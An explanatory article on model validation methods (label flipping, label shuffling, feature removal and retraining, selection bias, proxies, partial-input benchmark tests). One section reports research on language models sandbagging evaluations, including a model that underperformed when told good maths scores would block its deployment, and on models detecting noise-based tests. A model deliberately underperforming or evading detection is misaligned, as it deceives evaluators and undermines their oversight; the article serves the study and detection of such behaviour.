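The memorising model's score of 0.68 shows a weakness in the method. If even the best possible rule is right only 65% of the time, a model that learns this rule scores 0.65, less than the one that memorises. Flipping 40% of the labels would lower the memorising model's score to 0.52 and leave the other model's at 0.65, as long as training can still find the rule despite the wrong labels. The score also has the same problem as the slope with rare outcomes, since a model that predicts repayment for everybody gets 0.95.

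Zhang and colleagues tested Mutation Validation on 18 data sets with eight types of model. On the six artificial data sets, it recommended the right model 92% of the time, compared with 53% for cross-validation and 55% for accuracy on new test data. But the researchers counted a model as right if its decision boundary matched the known pattern, which they judged partly by eye. A low score also doesn't prove that a model predicts poorly. In one task, where a ring of one class surrounds the other, a decision tree scored only 0.69, almost the same as pure memorising, yet it classified practically all of 2,000 new points correctly. The researchers' case for simpler models also rests on other benefits, such as lower running costs, easier interpretation and less harm from wrong labels.

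Mutation Validation was also more consistent than cross-validation. In ten runs on car-evaluation data, it selected a tree depth of 7 every time, while cross-validation selected depths from 11 to 19. Some of this consistency comes from using all the training cases in every run, whereas cross-validation splits them differently each time.

Yu, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Comparison between Cross-Validation and Mutation-Validation in Model Selection*, independently tested how well the chosen models predict new cases, which matters more to most users. They used 12 data sets that the original team had not tried. On most of them, there was a more than 90% probability that the models chosen by the two methods performed within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Mutation Validation tended to choose simpler models and took less computation than cross-validation with five or ten folds.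 Some of the ties may be easy to achieve, however. In two of the data sets, fewer than 2.5% of cases belong to the rarer class, so if the scores are plain accuracy, even a model that always predicts the more common class would count as equivalent to a perfect one.

Mutation Validation did worse when Yu and colleagues predicted people's sex from brain scans with up to 4,950 features. In four of the six comparisons, cross-validation gained an advantage as they used more features. On the largest data set, with 764 people, Mutation Validation selected simpler models, which may have missed part of the pattern. On the smaller sets, with 158 and 186 people, its selections varied more from run to run. This is a serious limitation because Zhang and colleagues had recommended the method for small data sets. A lender could use it to narrow down a long list of settings with little computation, but should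 still compare the remaining settings on loans held back from training.

### Shuffling all the labels

In the most extreme version, the lender shuffles the outcomes among all 50,000 loans, which keeps the default rate at 5% but removes any real link between features and outcomes. It then reruns its whole procedure, including the split into training and test data, feature selection and tuning. Because there is nothing left to learn, the AUC on the test loans should be about 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means that information about the test outcomes has reached the model or that the scoring code is wrong.

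When a model scores above chance on shuffled labels, a common cause is that the features were selected before the data was split. Suppose a laboratory has 4,950 brain measurements for each of 158 people. Even with shuffled labels, about 50 of these measurements will have a correlation with the label above 0.2 or below −0.2 by luck. If the laboratory picks those 50 using everyone's labels and only then sets some people aside for testing, the correlations will hold in the test group too. The model will score above chance although it has learned nothing real. Selecting the features using the training group alone removes the problem.

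The test needs more than one run. With 500 defaulters among 10,000 test loans, chance alone produces AUCs between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of runs, so a single result of 0.52 is not a concern. An average of 0.52 over 100 separate shuffles would be a concern, because that average should lie within about 0.003 of 0.5. Accuracy is a poor metric here because defaults are rare.

The same runs can also show whether the real model has learned anything. If its AUC is higher than the AUCs from 99 shuffled runs, the probability of ranking first by luck is 1 in 100. This check is most useful for small data sets, where an AUC of 0.60 might be due to chance.

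A clean result doesn't rule out every kind of leakage. Suppose the loan data include the date a debt collector first called, which exists only for borrowers who have already missed payments. This feature would make the model look far more accurate than it could be for new applicants. Shuffling the outcomes breaks the link between the date and default, so the test gives an AUC of 0.5 and misses the fault. The lender has to find such features by checking when each value became available.

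Ordinary shuffling also fails to detect when the same borrowers appear in both the training and the test data, because it gives their loans unrelated outcomes. To check for this, the lender can give all of a borrower's loans the same random outcome. If the model then scores above chance, it is matching test loans to training loans from the same borrowers.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues reported that deep neural networks can fit random labels. Such networks can also predict well when trained on real labels, so the ability to memorise noise doesn't show that a network has learned nothing else. When labels are shuffled to test a large network, high training accuracy is therefore not a sign of a fault, and only the score on held-out data is relevant.

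The finding also limits the label-flipping methods. If a network trains until it fits every label, its slope is close to 0 whether or not it predicts well. The 2019 paper on Perturbed Model Validation acknowledges this and proposes the method for less flexible models. Developers can still apply label flipping to networks if they stop training early or limit memorising in other ways, but the result then depends on those limits. The 2023 study used Mutation Validation to choose the strength of one such limit, dropout, for a network that classifies small photographs. The method selected 0.4 in all ten runs, although validation and test accuracy were both highest at 0.2 every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best value lies between the two, but a developer who used 0.4 would have got a less accurate network than with 0.2.

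### Noise as a training aid

Developers also add noise during training to improve the model they intend to use, whereas in label flipping they train a model on altered data only to take a measurement and then discard it. Noise meant to improve a model usually alters the inputs or the network's internal values and leaves the labels correct, so that the model learns to give the same answer despite small changes. Dropout works similarly, by setting random internal values to zero during training. Recent language models rely on dropout less than earlier ones did, according to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026).

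In *A Novel Noise Injection-based Training Scheme for Better Model Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise inside small image networks and let training adjust the amount of noise along with the weights. Compared with ordinary training, this made the networks much more resistant to deliberate attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered images of digits and clothing.

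Developers who train with noise still need to test the finished model with noise, including errors unlike those in training. If the lender trains and tests with the same random income errors of £2,000, a good result may not carry over to applicants who mistakenly enter their monthly income instead of their annual income.

### Noise in a language model's weights

Testers can also add noise to the weights of a finished language model without retraining it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. They expected noise to make an ordinary model worse, but to improve a sandbagging model if it disrupted whatever was holding the model back. They raised the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five random draws, and divided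 the best accuracy under noise by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 for models working normally, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that had instructions, training or an incentive to underperform. In one case, the researchers gave Mistral Large a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 67% of 30 problems without noise, but two noisy versions solved all 30. Since the ratio uses the best of about 500 noisy versions, luck alone can push it above 1.

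Later trials were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the method on two models trained to hide some of their abilities. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not, and the results overlapped too much for a reliable test. False alarms are likely because noise can also improve ordinary models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that random changes to the weights often raise a model's score on a particular task, usually at the expense of other tasks, and that such improvements are more common in larger models. Some of the gains came only from better-formatted answers. A model might also detect the test. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the internal values of eight language models while they processed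 one of two sentences, and all eight could identify the affected sentence at least 80% of the time once the noise was strong enough. The study did not test whether models can detect noise in their weights or change their behaviour in response. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports better results from training a model on one correct example of the task. This restored full performance in every sandbagging case, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

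## Removing features and measuring the loss

Testers remove a feature such as income to see how the model performs with no usable values for it, rather than with less accurate ones as in a noise test. They can remove a feature in four main ways, and the loss they measure depends heavily on which one they choose.

### Four ways to remove a feature

**Overwriting** gives the feature the same value in every case. The lender could replace all the incomes in its test loans with the average income from the training loans. This is quick, but the replacement value matters. An income of £0 would make every applicant look destitute, which adds false information instead of removing information. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) discusses similar problems with other kinds of data, such as using zero to replace a blood sugar reading. If a tester replaces most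 of an image with plain grey, an oval patch of remaining pixels may look like a balloon. If the tester blurs the image instead, the model may still recognise what it shows.

**Shuffling** keeps the values realistic one at a time, but it breaks the link between income and everything else.

**Conditional drawing** replaces each income with one that would be plausible for that applicant. The lender trains a second model to predict income from debts, employer, postcode and the other features, then draws a random income from the range that model predicts. This removes only the information that income adds to the other features.

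**Dropping and retraining** deletes a feature's column and fits a new model. A variant shuffles the column in the training data before retraining, so the old and new models have the same number of features. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) consider this a fairer statistical comparison than deleting the column.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | How well does the finished model do if everyone has the same income? | One run through the test data |
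| Shuffling | How much does the finished model rely on each income belonging to the right person? | One run per shuffle, with several shuffles |
| Conditional drawing | How much does the finished model gain from the part of income that other features can't predict? | A second model, then several runs |
| Dropping and retraining | How well can a new model do without income? | Several training runs per feature |

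### A feature with an exact copy

A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose an outcome y equals x₁ + e, where x₁ is a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and e is unpredictable noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. A second feature, x₂, is an exact copy of x₁. The model predicts ½x₁ + ½x₂, and its score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

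| What the tester does | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Leaves the data alone | 0.25 |
| Shuffles x₁ | 0.75 |
| Sets x₁ to its mean | 0.50 |
| Draws x₁ from its distribution given x₂ | 0.25 |
| Drops x₁ and retrains | 0.25 |
| Drops both features and retrains | 1.25 |

On unaltered data the prediction equals x₁, so the only error left is e, with its variance of 0.25.

Shuffling replaces x₁ with the value x₁′ from another case, while x₂ keeps its true value. The error becomes ½(x₁ − x₁′) + e. The difference between the two unrelated values has a variance of 2, and squaring its weight of one half gives a quarter, so the variance of the error is ¼ × 2 + 0.25 = 0.75.

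Setting x₁ to its mean of 0 leaves a prediction of ½x₂, which is half as large as it should be. The error is ½x₁ + e, with variance ¼ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.50. The loss is half as large as with shuffling because the mean contains no information about the case, whereas a shuffled value contains wrong information.

Dropping x₁ and retraining does not increase the error, because the new model gives x₂ a weight of 1 and makes the same predictions as before. Replacing x₁ with a value drawn from its distribution given x₂ also leaves the predictions unchanged, because x₂ determines x₁ exactly. If the tester drops both features and retrains, the new model can only predict the average outcome, and its error is x₁ + e, with a variance of 1.25.

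Each feature on its own therefore seems worthless after retraining, although the two together reduce the error from 1.25 to 0.25. The lender should test closely related features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, as a group as well as one at a time. Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing pairs together and retraining. Testing every pair among 20 features takes 190 comparisons, so it makes sense to start with the most strongly correlated pairs.

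The result of shuffling also depends on how training happened to divide the weight between x₁ and x₂. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that shuffling a feature raises the squared error by an average of 2 × weight² × variance. Here the increase is 2 × ¼ × 1 = 0.5. If training had given x₁ all the weight, the predictions on real data would be the same, but shuffling x₁ would raise the error to 2.25, compared with 1.25 for a model with no features, and shuffling x₂ would have no effect.

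### Shuffling and extrapolation

In the example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data. Shuffling x₁ creates cases where they differ, such as x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, and training did not determine what the model should predict for them. A model that predicts 2x₁ − x₂ is as accurate on real data as one that predicts ½x₁ + ½x₂, but in this case the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 0.5. Shuffling x₁ raises the first model's error to 8.25, compared with 0.75 for the second.

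Hooker and Mentch object that when features are related, shuffling one of them forces the model to extrapolate, or predict for combinations far from any training data. They note that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests its predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

One demonstration of the effect used artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. The first five had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Rankings from random forests and neural networks placed the correlated pair above the three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, these rankings were correct. Rankings from linear regression were correct in both cases.

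In a simpler test, the outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Shuffling x₂ made it appear important in a random forest. It produced cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, a combination absent from the training data. For these cases, each tree predicted the average of a distant group of training cases, which could have a high or a low x₁ depending on where the tree had split. Neural networks trained on similar data gave widely different predictions for such combinations.

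The choice of method can also change how features rank on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values after training a random forest, but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled values. Someone who kept only the top-ranked features from the first test might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have made the next model worse.

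Their alternatives are conditional drawing, dropping and retraining, and shuffling and retraining, and all three gave similar rankings in their simulations. Each takes extra work, because the tester must either train new models or estimate how every feature depends on the others. They also make correlated features look less important. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being exact copies, and the outcome is still x₁ + e, dropping x₁ and retraining raises the error by only 0.19, because x₂ makes up for most of the loss. These methods avoid impossible cases but can make a feature look unimportant even when the finished model relies on it.

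Shuffling is still the right test when the real failure would create the same mismatches. If a fault in the lender's database could attach incomes to the wrong applicants, the model would have to handle applications that combine a high income with the debts and postcode of someone poor. For other purposes, the lender can check how unrealistic the shuffled loans are by training a classifier to tell them from real ones. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out loans would suggest that extrapolation is a minor concern, while 0.9 would mean that many shuffled loans look unlike real applications.

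### Drawing a feature-reduction curve

A feature-reduction curve shows how the score changes as the tester removes more and more features. For a curve with retraining, the steps are:

1. Rank the features using the training data only.
2. Remove the top 10% and train a new model on what remains.
3. Score the new model on held-out data without the same features.
4. Repeat at 20%, 30% and 50%, with several training runs at each level.
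5. Do the same with features removed in random order, using many different orders.

Suppose the lender's model has 20 features and gives these results:

| Features removed | AUC, highest-ranked first | AUC, average of random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The lender needs the random orders for comparison because removing half the features would probably hurt any model. The feature ranking is useful only if removing its top features hurts the model clearly more than removing random ones. With 19 random orders, a useless ranking would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the lowest curve. The lender can join the points on each curve with straight lines and summarise the curve by its average height between 0% and 50% of features removed. That gives about 0.72 for the ranked order and 0.78 for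 the random ones. Researchers often call the area under such a curve "AUC", so a reported AUC may describe either this curve or the model's ranking of defaulters.

Removing the lowest-ranked features first shows how many features the lender could stop collecting before the curve starts to fall. The lender should rank the features again after each removal, because a feature that looked redundant may become essential once its near-copy is gone.

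It is harder to decide whether to retune the model after removing features. Settings that suit 20 features may be wrong for ten, so if the lender keeps the original tree depth and learning rate, part of the drop in performance may come from unsuitable settings. Retuning at every step removes that problem but takes far more computation, and trying more settings at some steps than at others would distort the curve. A reasonable compromise is to keep the settings fixed for the main curve, retune at two or three points with the same number of attempts at each, and report both sets of results. All the tuning should use validation data.

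*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a paper on ranking features in tables, uses a similar procedure. It removes 5% to 50% of the features by setting them to their training mean in both the training and the test data, and then retrains the model. One of its data sets is the Taiwanese credit-card data from the Wells Fargo study, with 30,000 customers and 23 features. The original model is 77.4% accurate, but about 22% of these customers defaulted, so predicting repayment for everyone would be about 78% accurate. Accuracy therefore has almost no room to fall as features are removed, however good the ranking is, and AUC would be a better metric here.

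The paper's other data set, Adult, has 104 features after each category is converted to its own yes-or-no column. If every marital status has a column, deleting the "married" column removes no information, because a person with "no" in all the others must be married. Testers should therefore remove all the columns for an attribute, such as marital status, together.

Reduction curves can also describe a single prediction. The tester changes one applicant's features, one at a time, to those of a reference applicant and records the predicted risk after each change. Suppose the risk starts at 0.30, and changing missed payments lowers it by 0.12, debts by 0.08 and income by 0.04. In that order, the risk falls to 0.18, 0.10 and then 0.06. A straight line from 0.30 to 0.06 would pass through 0.22 and 0.14, so the curve lies 0.04 below the line at both intermediate steps. The reverse order would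 put the curve 0.04 above the line at both steps.

Hama and colleagues use the area between the curve and the straight line as a score. They prove that this score averages zero over all random orders if each feature's effect is independent of the others. If features interact, the average can differ from zero, so the tester has to calculate it. In their tests on Bangalore house prices and particle physics data, the best rankings overall came from Kernel SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes of the model's output between the reference case and the real one, was nearly as good and much faster.

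### Remove and Retrain

Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients are explanation methods, which score each feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. Because nobody knows the correct scores for a complex model, researchers needed a way to compare the methods. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. (Their lead author is Sara Hooker. The critic of shuffling is Giles Hooker.)

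In ROAR, the tester uses an explanation method to score every pixel in every training and test image. The tester then replaces the highest-scoring pixels of each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the method is at finding the important pixels, the lower the accuracy should be.

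Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels at five levels, from 10% to 90% of each image, and in a second version kept those pixels and replaced the rest. This produced 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. They tuned the learning rate and the length of training once for each collection.

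The network had an accuracy of 76.68% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. When the researchers replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost without retraining came from information that a new network couldn't recover. The rest were lost because the original network had never seen images like these.

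Three common methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both score many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad calculates the variance of the scores.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, it didn't fall until they had removed all 12. They acknowledge that ROAR can miss important features that have substitutes, since accuracy may not fall until the last substitute is removed. This is the same problem as with x₁ and x₂.

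### Criticisms based on information theory

ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the answer. The lender would have the same problem if it overwrote each applicant's most influential feature. That feature might usually be missed payments for high-risk applicants and income for the others. A retrained model could then learn that an overwritten missed-payments field means high risk, even though the number of missed payments is gone.

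In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They added increasing amounts of noise to the scores from an explanation method, assuming that more noise always makes an explanation worse. This gave them a known order of explanations, from best to worst, which a good test should recover. The table shows the correlation between this order and the result of removing the highest-scoring pixels. A value of −1 is perfect, and +1 means the order is exactly reversed.

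| Images | Explanation method | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | GradCAM | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GradCAM | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For GradCAM, which marks broad regions of an image, ROAR ranked the noisy explanations above the clean ones. F-Fidelity avoids this by training the network a little further on images with randomly removed pixels, so that the removals carry no information about the correct answer. It then removes a random subset of the pixels that the explanation marks as important, never more than were removed in training. The same network can be used to compare all the explanation methods, whereas ROAR requires training new networks for each.

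Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is also biased toward smoother maps of pixel scores. They blurred the maps without using the image or the model. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that this can't add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing method improved it in 74, though many of the improvements were small.

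The likely reason is that smooth maps remove whole regions, while scattered maps leave enough pixels for a new network to work out what is missing. Song and colleagues showed this on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal, neither of which used the model:

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
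| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

They also give a counterexample that applies to tabular data. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first of two features. An explanation method that always selects the first feature, whatever the model does, gets a perfect ROAR result because removing that feature destroys all the useful information. But the method doesn't show whether a particular model uses the first feature or the second. ROAR partly measures which features are informative in the data, so a method can do well without describing the model.

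These two biases can affect accuracy in opposite ways. Removing a whole smooth region hides the object, which lowers accuracy, but the region's outline may still reveal what the image shows, which raises it. A ROAR score alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

### The choice of coordinates

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR's result depends on how the data are represented. Suppose two kinds of image differ slightly in brightness at all of their 64 pixels, and any one pixel is enough to tell them apart. ROAR would have to remove all 64 pixels before accuracy fell. If the same information were stored as the average brightness and 63 differences between pixels, removing the average alone would make accuracy fall.

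GOAR gradually moves each image in the direction opposite to its explanation, instead of deleting whole pixels. A diffusion model, a network that turns noisy data into realistic data, then removes artificial patterns that would reveal the answer. Finally, the tester retrains the classifier and counts how many cases it has misclassified at any point so far.

Park and colleagues compared GOAR with ROAR on tables where a simple model provided the correct importance of each feature. On home-equity credit data, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.95 with one measure of agreement with the correct features, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.63. GOAR did not do equally well on every measure. On the Adult data, its correlation with agreement about the signs of the effects was only 0.15. GOAR also requires a diffusion model that works well for the data. Correcting all of CIFAR-10, a collection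 of small photographs, took three to four minutes on one graphics card, in addition to the retraining.

The objection matters less when the coordinates have a practical meaning. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels. Form fields are also a natural unit for a lender deciding whether to keep asking for income, since it can delete the income field but not "the average of income and debts".

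### Replacements for ROAR

Researchers have proposed several replacements but haven't settled on one. Remove and Debias, or ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the pattern of removal harder to detect. It works only for images. Song and colleagues found that it favours smooth maps, as ROAR does. Blurring the maps improved their ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

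In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest. Explanation methods often give negative scores to features that point to a different answer. ROAR leaves those features in place, and a retrained network can learn to use them. For example, a patch of fur may count against "cat" because it suggests "dog" more strongly, but it is still a useful clue after the cat's face is removed.

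Their fastest version retrains only the last layer of the network, with 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training time, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the other layers stay the same, the result also reflects the original network more closely. In tests on three small image collections, integrated gradients came first every time, although it had done worse than random removal under ROAR. Cai and colleagues treat this as support for their method because they had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win. That is weaker evidence than recovering a known order, as in the noise experiment on F-Fidelity. On a larger network called SwinT, integrated gradants was hardly better than random. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the best pixels, but that test barely separated the explanation methods.

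ROAR is still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, calls it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels, as ranked by its method, lowered a retrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, the largest drop among the methods compared. The findings of Song and colleagues are a reason to check how smooth the method's maps are before concluding that they describe the model better.

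Most of these criticisms don't apply to a lender that deletes the same column from every loan and retrains, because the pattern of removal doesn't differ between applicants and there are no smooth or scattered maps. Redundant features are still a problem, so the lender has to remove related features together.

### Selecting features before testing

A model looks better than it is if the developer selects its features before setting the test cases aside, as in the earlier example with brain measurements. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this effect in cancer research, where laboratories had reported almost perfect predictions from a few genes.

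One data set contained measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 healthy. The researchers shuffled the labels and then selected genes by repeatedly training a linear classifier and discarding the genes with the smallest weights. To estimate the error, they left out one sample at a time, trained the classifier on the others and checked its prediction for the one left out, but they used the genes they had already selected from all 62 samples.

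Across 20 shuffled data sets, this method gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with only eight. When the researchers repeated the gene selection inside each round of testing, the error was between 40% and 45%, as it should be for random guessing.

The bias was smaller with the real labels but still misleading. With another selection method on the colon data, the error seemed to be 6.5% with three genes, but the corrected error was about 15% even with more than seven genes. For a set of 72 leukaemia samples, the apparent error with three genes was zero, and the corrected error was about 5%.

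In cross-validation, the developer has to select the features again in every round, without using the cases held back in that round. The selected features will often differ between rounds, so the average score applies to the whole selection procedure, not to one particular list of features.

Even when the error is measured correctly, removing features can show that a much smaller model predicts about as well. Ambroise and McLachlan found that the corrected error stayed almost constant as they removed genes until about 64 were left, and rose sharply when they removed more. Most of the genes were therefore unnecessary for prediction.

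The bias grows with the number of candidate features and shrinks with the number of cases. It would be small for a lender choosing among 20 features with 50,000 loans, but much larger with 3,000 features from a data broker and 200 loans. The same bias arises if the lender draws a reduction curve on the test loans, picks the number of features with the highest AUC and reports that AUC as the final result. Tuning other settings on the test loans has a similar effect.

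### "A small loss means the model ignores the feature"

The duplicate-feature example disproves this. The model gives x₁ half the weight, but dropping x₁ and retraining causes no loss, because the new model relies on x₂.

Even a test of the finished model can miss a feature the model uses. Suppose the loan model uses employer only for the 1% of applicants who work at one struggling company. Shuffling employer would barely change the AUC, even though the feature might determine whether those applicants get a loan. A model can also use a feature in a way that changes many decisions without improving its predictions, so removing the feature leaves the score unchanged.

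To find out whether the model ignores a feature, the lender should look at predictions instead of scores. It can vary the feature across its full range for many applicants and count how many predictions change. If the model is made of decision trees, the lender can check more directly whether any tree uses the feature or another input calculated from it. If none does, the model ignores the feature.

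### "A large loss means the feature causes the outcome"

In the same example, only x₁ determines the outcome, and x₂ is a copy of x₁. Shuffling x₂ still raises the error from 0.25 to 0.75, exactly as shuffling x₁ does. The test measures what the model relies on, and the model can't distinguish two features with identical values.

Removing missed payments from the lender's model might cause the largest drop in AUC. Missed payments could result from a problem, such as unstable work, that also leads to default. Erasing them from people's records would not make those people more likely to repay. To learn whether a change would reduce defaults, the lender would have to try it, for instance by offering a randomly chosen group of borrowers a different payment date and comparing their default rate with everyone else's.

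### "Removing a protected attribute removes its influence"

Suppose x₁ is a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and x₂ is a proxy, another feature that carries the same information. A model retrained without x₁ still makes exactly the same prediction for each person as the original did.

Real proxies are rarely perfect copies, but they can still have a large effect. Hama and colleagues point out that a model that does not use race may still have a discriminatory effect because of associations among its other features. Suppose a model refuses 20% of applicants in one area and 5% in another. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the first area, and everyone else lives in the second, the refusal rates are:

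- Group A: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
- Group B: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

The model refuses people in group A about twice as often, although it uses only the area. Deleting the area might not help much either if employer and income together predict where people live.

The lender can look for proxies by training a separate model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. An AUC well above 0.5 on held-out applicants means the features contain information about the attribute, possibly spread over several of them. That doesn't prove the loan model uses this information, so the lender should also compare refusal rates and error rates between the groups. Both checks require data on the protected attribute for at least a sample of applicants, even though the loan model never receives it.

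## Withholding a whole input, such as the image or the question

Many models take more than one input, such as an image and a question about it. A tester can withhold one input and score the model using only the rest. If a benchmark (a published set of questions with known answers) measures the ability to read X-rays, a model that never receives the X-rays should do no better than guessing.

When such a model scores well, it may be using a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the skill under test. Shortcuts include clues in the wording or answer options, prior knowledge, and test items memorised from the training data. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from benchmarks of spatial reasoning. In one, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In another, books are the closer object in 60 of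 the 64 depth questions that mention them. A model can also estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it, because it knows how tall refrigerators usually are.

Testers can also withhold the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tested models on its Polish benchmark once without the image and once with only the image and any answer options. A high score without the question would suggest that the right option stands out from the others.

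### Where the test comes from

In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction contains "not", and the neutral hypothesis gives her a purpose, helping to provide for her family. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It predicted the labels much better than always guessing the most common one. Poliak and colleagues reported the same effect that year, and *HypoNLI* (2020) uses their name for it, "hypothesis-only bias".

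*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so the models' writing may share some patterns.

Early research on answering questions about pictures also tested models without the image. The paper that introduced the VQA data set reported scores for models that read only the question. On Visual7W, another data set, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also received the image.

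A chance-level score on partial input doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of clues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng and colleagues hid each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. There were nine pairs, three for each label, and neither word revealed the label by itself, so a model given only one sentence could only guess. A model given both could get every answer right by matching the code words, without understanding either sentence.

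### Microsoft's stress tests

For *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested leading models of the time on 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They also selected 175 NEJM questions that people can't answer without the image. These have five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Each table cell shows accuracy with the image and then without it.

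| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

Four of the five models scored well above 20% on the selected questions without the image. GPT-4o scored far lower because it often declined to answer.

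The researchers then changed the answer options on these 175 questions to find out where the extra points came from. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%, and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, but left o4-mini's unchanged. This is weak evidence that the models relied on the position of the answer. GPT-5 had a net loss of only ten questions, which could be chance if reordering changed many answers in both directions.

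Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When all four were replaced with plausible alternatives, the same four models scored between 17% and 20% without the image, which is about chance. The question and the right answer hadn't changed, so the models' earlier above-chance scores depended on the original wrong options. The models may have recognised the set of options from training, or used the patient's history to rule some of them out. With the image, accuracy rose to between 85% and 93%. The researchers suggest that models rely more on the image when textual clues are weaker, but the new options may also have been easier to rule out from the image.

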